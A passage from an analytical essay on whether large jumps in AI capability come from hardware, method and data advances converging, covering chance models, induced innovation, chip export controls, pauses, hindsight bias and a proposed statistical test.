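By late 2025, AI systems were doing more of the research, which is another possible cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most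 informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up came simply from progress becoming easier, and gives reinforcement learning as an example. This explanation has different implications for overhangs than faster research does. If reinforcement learning was drawing on spare chips and existing models, its contribution should fade as labs use up the slack. Faster research could continue for longer and would also add new methods.

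## Chance, inducement and common causes in the timing of advances

Advances in hardware, methods and data could come close together by chance alone. Suppose the three kinds arrive independently and at random, at average rates of a, b and c per year. We can then calculate how often one of each should arrive within a span of w years.

Start with the cases in which hardware comes first. In the w years after any hardware advance, we should expect bw advances in methods and cw in data, which makes bw × cw possible triples. Hardware advances arrive at a rate of a per year, so triples that start with hardware occur at a rate of a × bw × cw, or abcw². The same reasoning gives abcw² for triples that start with methods and again for triples that start with data. In total,

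$\text{triples per year} = 3abc \cdot w^2$

If each kind of advance comes once every five years on average, a, b and c are all 0.2, and the rate is 0.024w². A triple then occurs about once every 42 years for a one-year span and about once every 10 years for a two-year span.

| Average gap between advances of each kind | One triple within a one-year span | One triple within a two-year span |
|---|---|---|
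| 10 years | Every 333 years | Every 83 years |
| 5 years | Every 42 years | Every 10 years |
| 2.5 years | Every 5 years | Every 1.3 years |

(The formula counts every possible triple. If two advances in methods follow the same hardware advance, it counts both. Counting each starting advance only once changes the five-year row to about 51 and 15 years.)

Doubling the time window makes chance coincidences of hardware, algorithm and data advances four times as common, and doubling the pace of all three makes them eight times as common. Three major breakthroughs are therefore unlikely to coincide by chance within a year, but minor improvements, which are more frequent, should do so often.

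We can test this on real dates from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 innovations used to pre-train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They date from 2014 to 2024 and include eight changes to model architecture, four to the handling of text and data, and nine ways of spreading training over many chips. If the dates were scattered at random over the 11 years, we would expect about seven triples within a one-year span. There are 13, in two clusters, one around late 2019 and the other in the year to May 2024.

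Much of the difference probably comes from the growth of the field, since far fewer people worked on large language models before the transformer. Starting the count when the transformer appeared, in June 2017, raises the expected number of triples to about ten. The remaining gap could easily be chance, because a single well-placed date can add several triples.

### Waiting for the last input

The chance model describes when advances arrive, which can be long before their release. If each input is useless without the others, the early ones go unused until the last one arrives. For example, a method from 1990, a dataset from 2005 and a chip from 2012 would all come into use in 2012. The method and the dataset would be overhangs released at the same time, even though they arrived 15 years apart.

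Releases like this should be much more common than coincident arrivals. If each input again takes five years to arrive on average, the first arrives after about 1.7 years, the second about 2.5 years later, and the third about five years after that. A complete set therefore takes about nine years, compared with 42 years for all three to arrive by chance within a one-year span.

The size of the jump depends partly on how much the inputs grow while they wait. In this example, the earliest input waits 7.5 years on average and the next one five. An unused idea may be worth no more after that wait, but chips keep improving. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. At that rate, a given budget buys about 20 times as much computing after 7.5 years and about seven times as much after five.

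The other inputs also limit the jump. Suppose capability depends on whichever input is scarcest, and a new method arrives when there is 20 times as much hardware as before but only seven times as much data. Capability then rises sevenfold, and some of the hardware goes unused. The jump is also smaller if the last input arrives in instalments.

The largest jumps should therefore come when one essential input arrives very late while the others keep growing. Three advances arriving in the same year are less worrying. They have had no time to build up a stock, so their joint effect is about what three ordinary advances would give.

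Optical cables may be an example. Most generations of cable needed one significant design change, but the move from the third generation to the fourth needed three that worked together. The fourth generation came late, and performance then rose fast enough to return to the earlier trend.

In the AI cases, the last input to arrive was a dataset for AlexNet, a method for AlphaFold 2 and a willing developer for GPT-3. Nobody built graphics chips or ImageNet with neural networks in mind, but inputs that arrive at different times can still be released together.

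### How one advance can bring on another

So far we have assumed that advances arrive independently. Economists have long argued that they often don't, because the price or abundance of an input affects what people try to invent. John Hicks proposed this idea, called induced innovation, in 1932. He argued that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. W. E. G. Salter later objected that a firm gains from cutting any cost, so it has no special reason to save on the input whose price has risen.

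Nathan Rosenberg offered a more practical mechanism in 1969. He thought that engineers direct their efforts at obvious bottlenecks, which he called focusing devices. For example, high-speed steel made it possible to cut metal much faster, but existing machine tools weren't strong enough to take advantage of it. This created an overhang that engineers could see how to release, and they redesigned the machines.

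Daron Acemoglu's 2002 theory of directed technical change adds the size of the market. Inventors have a reason to improve the use of a scarce input, because its products command high prices, but also a reason to improve the use of an abundant one, because more people will use the invention. The elasticity of substitution, σ, determines which reason is stronger. In his basic model,

$\frac{A_1}{A_2} \propto \left(\frac{x_1}{x_2}\right)^{\sigma - 1}$

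where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two inputs, and A₁ and A₂ measure how productive technology has made each of them. If σ is 2 and the relative supply of chips doubles, research makes chips twice as productive relative to the other input. If σ is one half, it makes the other input about 1.4 times as productive relative to chips. In both cases the new technology makes the extra chips more valuable, because with a low elasticity the best way to use more chips is to improve whatever they need. Inducement of this kind would tend to bring releases of hardware and methods closer together.

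Even fairly weak inducement could matter more than chance. If advances in hardware and methods each come every five years, a pair should fall within a year of each other by chance about once every 12.5 years. If half of hardware advances prompted a new method within a year, that would add another pair every ten years.

Studies of simultaneous discovery raise a similar question, although they examine several people making the same discovery rather than different advances happening at the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922 and argued that inventions become more or less inevitable once the knowledge they need is available. Robert Merton later studied 264 cases, of which 179 had two independent discoverers and 51 had three.

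Dean Simonton argued that chance could produce much of this pattern. If many people try to make each discovery and each has a small chance of success, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. Merton's counts of discoveries made by two and by three people then imply an average of about 0.85 successes per possible discovery. At that average, 43 percent of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 36 percent have one, and 21 percent have two or more.

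The same average predicts about 11 discoveries with four discoverers, two with five, and almost none with more. Merton found 17, six and 11. Chance can therefore explain most of his cases, but some discoveries had more independent discoverers than chance predicts, which suggests that the conditions for them were especially good.

In AI, copying can look like simultaneous discovery. Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Seeing that something works is a strong reason to try it, so these later models aren't independent evidence that conditions had already made the advance likely.

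### Do methods follow hardware?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests a link between compute and methods even closer than inducement. The transformer and the better split of compute between model size and training text bring larger gains in larger training runs, so growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in methods. If so, the gains from a good method can take years to be fully released, because developers get more out of it each time they can afford a larger run.

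The paper can't show that compute was the cause, though. It converts compute into dates by assuming that compute grows at a steady rate, so compute and time always increase together. A period when compute departed from that rate would be more informative. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data probably explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

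Barnett's catalogue also helps answer whether researchers need large computers to find new methods. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments that the original paper reported. The transformer's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute. For the rest, compute grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.4.

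Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more on their experiments. The growth in the computing they used fits the idea that hardware leads to new methods, but researchers may simply use whatever computers they have. Barnett also calculates that a cap on compute would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, whether it was set at the amount used to train GPT-2 or at the capacity of eight H100 chips.

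Hardware therefore doesn't seem to have held back many of these discoveries, although the estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs real training runs would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and hardware could become a more serious constraint.

The catalogue's best example of inducement is probably its nine techniques for spreading training over many chips. The oldest dates from November 2018, and one was run on a system with more than 5,000 times the capacity of the machine that trained the first transformers. These techniques have little use in a lab with eight chips, but without them a lab with thousands would leave much of its hardware idle. This resembles Rosenberg's account of high-speed steel.

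The evidence is mixed for more basic ideas. The post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the largest advances have historically needed large amounts of compute. A commenter replied that researchers originally found three of these advances, including the transformer and mixtures of experts, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly seven orders of magnitude below current frontier runs.

Both could be right, because inventing a method is different from discovering how good it is. Limited compute could delay the recognition of scale-dependent methods more than their invention.

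### Do better methods lead to more hardware?

Better algorithms could also induce more spending on hardware. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its efficient V3 and R1 models, many commentators predicted that AI companies would buy fewer chips, but an early 2025 essay for Epoch AI argues that better methods should increase spending. The essay's first reason is that they improve the model a lab can expect from a very large training run, which makes the run a better investment. The second is that they make AI services cheaper, and if AI can replace enough other things people pay for, such as human labour, total spending on it will rise.

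Some algorithmic improvements give labs more reason to buy chips than others. According to the essay, DeepSeek's main changes to V3 should keep working at the largest scales, which gives leading labs a reason to build bigger models. Distillation gives them much less reason to buy chips because it helps little at the frontier.

The main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving rapidly. This disproves the claim that greater efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. Growing optimism about AI could have increased funding for both research and chips.

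The history of ordinary computers suggests that the effect can also reverse. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, but the share then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. According to the essay, AI probably won't follow the same path soon, because it might replace a great deal of human work.

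Within a single lab, the direction is uncertain too. As Whitfill points out, better methods could go with either more scaling or less.

### Did chip controls make Chinese labs more efficient?

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. If scarcity induces efficiency, the restrictions should have led Chinese labs to better methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that DeepSeek's engineers concentrated on efficient training because they did not have unlimited computing power. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) calls this reasoning flawed, partly because leading American companies also work constantly on efficiency.

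DeepSeek-V3 is only weak evidence that scarcity induces advances, because large differences between two models are common. It performed about as well as the largest Llama 3 model, or better, with roughly a tenth of the training compute, and came out only five months later. Even if methods improve tenfold a year, five months should bring only a 2.6-fold gain. But GPT-5 had a fivefold advantage over Grok 4, and both come from American companies that the controls don't restrict.

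It is also hard to describe DeepSeek's methods as products of small experiments. Five of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue are DeepSeek's own, and four of those are among the eight that used the most compute, at roughly 10²³ FLOP each. (This may partly reflect how DeepSeek reports its work, since a paper that introduces a large model includes the cost of training it.)

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a shift across a much larger body of research. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for six topics related to saving compute, such as compressing models or running them on small devices. They found that China's output on these topics had risen more than that of the United States since the third quarter of 2022.

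The comparison uses numbers of papers rather than shares, so overall growth in research can look like a change in priorities. Suppose China and the United States each start with 1,000 papers a quarter on saving compute. Research output in every field then doubles in China and grows by half in the United States. China would now publish 500 more of these papers a quarter, though neither country had changed its priorities. Chinese AI research did grow quickly in this period, so the result is compatible with inducement but can't establish it.

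The best causal evidence that export controls can induce innovation comes from a 2007 American restriction on goods with both civilian and military uses. The government had proposed to control 77 product categories but removed 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had been importing the controlled products with firms that had imported only products in the 18 removed categories.

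The value of the controlled goods that the affected firms imported from the United States fell by almost 90 percent of its earlier average. These firms increased their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent. Their patents rose both in fields related to the controlled goods and in other fields. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods had a narrower response. They more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies.

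This makes it hard to dismiss inducement altogether, but the study covers manufacturers, not AI labs, and more patents don't necessarily mean better technology. The study also suggests that firms respond to a shortage partly by trying to make the missing input themselves. In AI, chip controls might lead to better Chinese chips as well as, or instead of, more efficient training methods.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho gives several reasons to doubt that labs with few chips will out-invent richer rivals. Such labs may have more reason to try risky ideas, since a failed training run costs them less, but most compute at AI companies goes to experiments, and a lab with a tenth of the chips can run fewer of them. Richer labs can also pay more for researchers. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, though this is weaker evidence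 than it looks because those companies also employed many of the people in the field.

Acemoglu's model predicts that scarce chips will lead to methods that make each chip more productive only if σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, labs with plenty of chips have more reason to develop those methods. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1, so the model doesn't settle the argument.

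### Booms

Three advances can also coincide because they share a cause. In AI, the most obvious candidate is investment, since it pays for chips, researchers and data. OpenAI and Anthropic have each spent billions of dollars on data, according to Ho's review for Epoch AI. American companies are also building data centres on a very large scale.

A common cause can make coincidences more frequent without making any single kind of advance more common. Suppose good and bad times for investment are equally long. In good times, advances in hardware, methods and data each arrive at a rate of 0.35 a year, and in bad times at 0.05. The average is still 0.2, or one every five years. But triples within a one-year span now occur about once in 16 years instead of once in 42, because nearly all of them happen in the good times. (This ignores spans that include parts of both.)

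But a boom doesn't necessarily create large overhangs. Companies that spend heavily on chips usually want to use them, and hire people to make sure they can. A boom can therefore bring several advances in quick succession without leaving much unused for long, while a pause is more likely to let unused resources build up.

### Pauses

Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips continued to improve. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train models with much more compute than before. Any methods or data that had accumulated would come into use at about the same time because the ban had held them all back, so the timing would not be due to chance.

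In 2023 one researcher looked for something similar in other technologies, using 21 case studies by AI Impacts and a database of 135 technologies, which together provided several hundred graphs. The researcher wanted examples of steady progress that stopped for an outside reason, then resumed quickly and caught up with the old trend because an important input had improved during the pause.

Only the land speed record came close to returning to its old trend after an interruption. The Second World War stopped record-breaking in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947 there was little progress until 1963. The war and military aviation had produced jet engines, but private buyers could get them only after about 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend. Progress then stopped again.

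Other candidates are less convincing. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign that better production methods had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. US naval tonnage grew more than fivefold between 1940 and 1945, after years of treaty limits on warships, but the country was at war, and some of the tonnage data seem to be wrong by a factor of ten.

Examples may be scarce for several reasons. Temporary bans often become permanent, or give way to stricter rules. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields and may be slow to return. A ban can also slow improvement in the input itself. Makers of record-breaking cars were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so engines would have improved without them, but AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips.

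The search is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because very few of the technologies had a pause imposed from outside that later ended completely. Only those few test whether progress recovers quickly, and one of them, the land speed record, partly did. The result is a good reason not to assume that progress will return to its old trend after a pause, but it can't show that a jump is unlikely.

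If compute per dollar kept growing at its current 1.49-fold a year during a five-year pause in AI, the same budget would buy about seven times as much compute at the end. Methods might also keep improving, since Barnett found that about half of past innovations needed only modest computers. If they advanced at half their usual pace on a logarithmic scale, or about 1.7-fold a year, they would add a factor of nearly 16. The two stored gains multiply to about 115, equal to about one and three-quarter years of progress at the ordinary rate of 15-fold a year.

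That is much less than the five years lost, mainly because rising budgets contribute so much to ordinary growth and don't accumulate during a pause. The jump could be far larger if investors waited until the ban ended and then spent five years' worth of increases at once, provided chipmakers had built enough chips. If investors had lost interest, the jump could be smaller than the estimate.

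## Hindsight and selection in accounts of converging breakthroughs

Most of the evidence that advances in AI hardware, algorithms and data coincide comes from looking back at what went into famous breakthroughs. This can produce a convincing pattern even when the timing of the advances had nothing to do with the breakthrough.

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 review published by Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years.

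| Advance | Main algorithm | Age in years | Main dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences | 10 | Recordings of *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts | 3 |
| IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, 1997 | NegaScout, a way of searching through moves | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
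| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical machine translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens from web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia and similar sites | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet recognises objects almost as well as people, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error | 23 | A collection of more than 50 Atari games | 2 |

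The algorithms were about 18 years old on average and the datasets less than three. Even the newest algorithm was older than the oldest dataset. Wissner-Gross suggested that data had been the limiting factor, and that the algorithms behind breakthroughs often sit in the literature until a good dataset becomes available. That would mean new data kept releasing an algorithm overhang. The table seems to support his hypothesis, but much of the pattern could come from how he chose the cases and dates.

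### When does an ingredient's age begin?

The review dates each algorithm from its first publication, although in five of the six cases the system used a later variant, but it dates Watson's dataset from its last update. Counting from 2001, when Wikipedia opened, would make Watson's data ten years old instead of one and raise the average age of all six datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2. Similarly, Google gathered its web pages in 2005, but people had been writing them for more than a decade. The Atari games came from the 1970s and 1980s, and only the software that let AI programs play them was new.

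The ages of the algorithms are just as flexible. GoogLeNet's algorithm could be zero years old, since its design was new in 2014, or 35, if we follow Schmidhuber and trace convolutional networks to Fukushima's work of 1979.

Two advances since the review show how much this matters. GPT-3 used the transformer, then three years old, and text from Common Crawl, an archive more than ten years old. AlphaFold 2 also drew on the transformer, and learned from an archive of protein structures that opened in 1971. In both cases the data was older than the algorithm. But someone who wanted to defend the original pattern could just as reasonably date GPT-3's method from 1986, when Hinton and colleagues popularised backpropagation, and AlphaFold 2's data from 2018, when the last structures it trained on came out.

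Wissner-Gross also predicted that, given the right datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions or pass standard exams within a few years. Language models later did both, but they used the transformer, which appeared the year after his review, and far more computing power.

The review gives no dates for hardware and says only that people optimise old algorithms for the computers of the day. Neural networks on graphics chips began setting records in 2010, four years before GoogLeNet. The review also dates ImageNet to four years before GoogLeNet, so the timing fits a hardware bottleneck just as well as a data bottleneck.

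Some of the datasets were also the tests used to measure progress. Nobody could report a near-human score on ImageNet before ImageNet existed, and people who design tests probably avoid ones that look hopeless. We should therefore expect a fairly short gap between a dataset's release and the first impressive result on it, whatever was holding the field back.

### Only successes on the list

A list of breakthroughs can't show how often the same ingredients led nowhere. Krakovsky (2004) describes how Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, illustrates this problem for his students at Stanford: all successful executives brush their teeth, but nobody thinks toothbrushing made them successful. Denrell became interested in the problem at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and good at winning support for ideas that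 others doubted. Denrell thought anyone who wanted to fail spectacularly would need the same qualities.

Every breakthrough in Wissner-Gross's list followed a fairly recent dataset. To know whether that matters, we'd also need to know how often a new dataset appeared and no breakthrough followed. Suppose a field gets a useful new dataset every 2.7 years on average, at random times. If we then pick any date at all, the newest dataset will be 2.7 years old on average, which is the figure in the review. The datasets would look just as recent if they had no influence on the timing of breakthroughs. (This assumes that the reviewer always picks the newest relevant dataset.)

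Failures are also hard to find. Krakovsky notes that companies with unsuccessful strategies close or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce. The same is probably true of AI research, since labs have little reason to publish a training run that went badly.

Some disappointing uses of graphics chips were documented, such as Scherer and Behnke's network of 2009 and the Amsterdam team's ImageNet entry of 2011. Each lacked either a large set of detailed photographs or a neural network, so they don't show that combining hardware, algorithm and data can still disappoint.

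The closest case is the Chinese character network, which combined a graphics chip, a neural network and a large dataset. It removed about as large a share of errors as AlexNet did but is far less well known, so a list of publicised breakthroughs would miss this technical success. A proper search for cases where inputs came together with little result would have to include many much more obscure projects.

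### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight affects which ingredients people notice. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events and asked them to judge how likely each of four possible outcomes was. Some students read only the background, while others also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, whether or not it really had.

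Fischhoff asked students to judge how likely the possible outcomes of past events were, including a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who read only the background gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students who thought an outcome had happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

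The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected how relevant they found the facts. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Fischhoff also found that people were largely unaware of the effect and overestimated how much they would have known without being told the outcome.

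Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a record of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants, and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025. In another experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged the actual outcome to be 61 percent likely in hindsight and 50 percent likely in foresight. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their own forecasts shifted towards the outcome, but they rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. So hindsight probably inflates estimates of likelihood, but its effects on other judgements are less certain. None of these experiments tested people writing the history of their own field.

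Fischhoff's result on relevance matters most for stories of convergence. To someone who knows that AlexNet won, CUDA and ImageNet seem obviously the important developments of the late 2000s, but at the time interest in CUDA was falling and Li herself had doubts about ImageNet. Papers and statements from before a breakthrough are therefore better evidence about its ingredients than interviews given ten years later.

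### How many triples are there to find?

*Lecture 5*, from a university statistics course, follows Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller (1989) in defining a coincidence as a surprising combination of events that seem meaningfully related but have no apparent causal connection. Its main example is shared birthdays. In a room of 85 people, the chance that somebody shares your birthday is 21 percent, but the chance that at least two people share a birthday is over 99.99 percent because there are 3,570 possible pairs.

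A historian explaining a breakthrough has a similar choice. Suppose the historian considers ten kinds of ingredient: processors, memory, links between chips, storage, programming tools, training methods, model designs, datasets, labelling services and funding. These make 120 possible groups of three. Suppose also that each ingredient advances once every five years on average. Under the chance model in the last section, advances in a particular group of three should fall within a one-year span about once in 42 years. With 120 groups to choose from, this should happen in at least one of them about three times a year.

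Many of these triples overlap. There are only about two advances a year in total, but a single busy year with five different kinds of advance contains ten triples. A more realistic calculation starts from a breakthrough at a random date and works backward. The table gives the chance that three kinds of ingredient had all advanced recently, even though all of them were unrelated to the breakthrough.

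| How far back the historian looks | Three kinds named in advance | Any three of the ten kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6% | 27% |
| 2 years | 4% | 69% |
| 3 years | 9% | 90% |

A historian who can choose the ingredients afterwards and look back three years will almost always find a convergence. AlexNet's three inputs also count as coincident only if the period is about three years long.

This applies to AI too, even though most accounts name the same three ingredients of hardware, methods and data. Naming these categories beforehand doesn't help much if they are so broad that almost anything can count as an advance in one of them. In the list of ten, the first four could count as hardware, the next three as methods and the two after that as data. An advance in each category would then fall within a single year by chance about once every 21 months.

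### Large jumps without a convergence

If convergence were the usual cause of large jumps, we'd expect to see it in other technologies too. The best collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. Ten events put some measure more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of this size.

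According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts drew its cases from about ninety suggestions, which it collected by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. It had no formal procedure for choosing among them, and about fifty remained unexamined or unfinished. Because AI Impacts was looking for jumps, it treats the 32 percent as a loose upper bound on how common they are.

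This selection favours large jumps, but it doesn't obviously favour jumps with one cause or with several. We can therefore use the ten events to ask how often large jumps involve a convergence. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the background to each event.

| Event | What jumped | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Unclear, but four even taller pyramids followed within about a century |
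| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | The first cable had failed, so ships were again the fastest option |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | Germany wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away |
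| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Planes that were already fast gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | A very valuable crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | New physics and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missiles, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | Rockets that were already fast gained enough range |
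| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | Researchers found an unexpected family of materials |

At least three of these look like large jumps with one main cause. Grace suggests that a gun like the Paris Gun had been feasible for some time but nobody had thought it worth building. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. The superconductor came from a single line of research, the year after a related material surprised physicists.

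The transatlantic flight and the missile look more like overhangs. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed was no use for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. This looks more like the release of one overhang than of several at once.

Nuclear weapons are the best candidate for a convergence, since they combined a recent discovery in physics with a huge rise in spending. But the discovery was a good reason to spend the money, so their timing wasn't independent.

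Hindsight can also distort these explanations, for example by crediting the *Great Eastern* to Brunel and leaving out the engines and ironworks he relied on. Grace's descriptions are brief, and she wasn't trying to count causes. The ten cases suggest that large jumps don't need several inputs to arrive together. But we can't use them to estimate how often a convergence produces a jump, because AI Impacts didn't look for convergences that didn't produce one.

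The way AI Impacts measures a jump also excludes overhangs that build up during a delay and, when released, only bring progress back to its earlier trend. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then gains everything the old trend would have predicted, the jump counts as zero. The fourth generation of optical cables in the last section is an example of such an overhang.

Fame is a poor guide to the size of a jump. Grace found no clear jump in syphilis treatment from penicillin, and thinks Eli Whitney's cotton gin produced at most a moderate one. AlexNet was also only a few years ahead of its short trend. Because Wissner-Gross chose his six advances by publicity, he may have missed larger jumps that got less of it.

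Nuño Sempere used a less selective sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, and judged that 12 of them (24 percent) had a big one. He relied mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry, and guessed that about four of the 12 would survive a more thorough check. A comment from AI Impacts gives his caution some support. The group had already studied eight of his technologies and confirmed big jumps in only three, while Sempere had listed seven of the eight as plausible big jumps.

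### What selection can't explain away

Hindsight and selection biases explain why stories about breakthroughs look alike, but they don't show that any particular story is wrong. Researchers can use ablations to investigate whether AlexNet needed a graphics chip, a neural network and a large dataset, and the answer doesn't depend on how many failures elsewhere have been forgotten.

Some of the evidence already exists. An ordinary processor could have trained AlexNet, though far more slowly. AlphaFold 2 kept most of its accuracy on the contest proteins without its two large sequence databases.

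GoogLeNet partly tests Wissner-Gross's hypothesis. Between the 2010 and 2014 ImageNet contests, better methods and hardware cut the winning error rate by about three quarters while the training images stayed the same, so the dataset can't have been enough by itself. Training GoogLeNet on the smaller collections that existed before ImageNet would complete the test. If it did badly, the breakthrough needed both the dataset and the better methods and hardware, and the dataset could still have set the earliest possible date for it.

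Ablations can't show why the inputs became available when they did. If a system needs three inputs, removing them one at a time would give the same results whether they came together by chance or because one led to the others.

### A fair test

To find out whether convergences lead to unusually large jumps, researchers would need to start from the inputs rather than the breakthroughs. They could take every AI benchmark published between, say, 2012 and 2020, including those that nobody solved or that people stopped using. They would then divide each benchmark's history into two-year periods and record which inputs (hardware, methods or data) had a major advance in each.

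Researchers have to define a major advance before looking for cases of convergence. It might be a threefold fall in the price of computing, a method shown in independent replications to halve the compute needed, or a public dataset ten times larger than the last. All three need the same dating rule, such as the first day an outside team could use them. Ideally, the people who date the advances wouldn't know how the benchmark scores changed, so hindsight couldn't affect which advances they count.

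The researchers would also have to choose a scale and a trend in advance. AlexNet's lead over its trend ranges from 2.5 to 13 years depending on those choices, so making them afterwards could easily create a jump or hide one. One reasonable rule would be to extrapolate the logarithm of the error rate from earlier results only, and to count any result at least three years ahead of that trend as a jump. The test would then compare periods with advances in all three inputs, in two, in one and in none.

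Such a test would have to be large. Suppose jumps follow 10 percent of ordinary periods and 30 percent of periods with all three advances. Researchers would need about 62 periods of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If each input has a major advance once every five years on average, only about 3.6 percent of two-year periods would contain all three by chance. Finding 62 of them would take more than 1,700 periods.

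Even 1,700 periods are probably too few, because benchmarks share hardware. A new generation of chips would count as an advance for every benchmark at once, so these periods would contain much less information than 1,700 independent cases.

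## Coincidences that could still happen

A test with 1,700 periods would take too long to help us forecast the next few years. But we can examine the coincidences that people hope for or fear one at a time, and roughly estimate how large a jump each would bring. Effective compute has recently grown about 15-fold a year, so a 15-fold release equals one year of ordinary progress and a 225-fold release equals two. Most of the estimates below depend on at least one guess.

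### A learner that needs as little data as a person

In June 2026, Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* compared how much text people and AI models learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. A method that learned as efficiently as a person would release a data overhang and a hardware overhang at once. Developers already have the text but get little from each token, and they already have the chips but use them to process all that text.

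Larger models need less data, so developers might hope to close the gap by scaling up. The Chinchilla law gives a limit to how far this could go. In a model that divides its compute well, the size term is 0.28/0.34 times the data term. Infinitely many parameters would remove the size term, and the data term could then grow by the same amount without raising the loss:

$\frac{D_{\text{old}}}{D_{\text{new}}} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$

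Even an infinitely large model would therefore cut the text needed by a factor of only about 8.5. Dwarkesh rounds this to ten, and the corrected constants give about seven. The best methods for scarce text, such as ensembles, have brought gains of a similar size, and all of these figures are far below 50,000.

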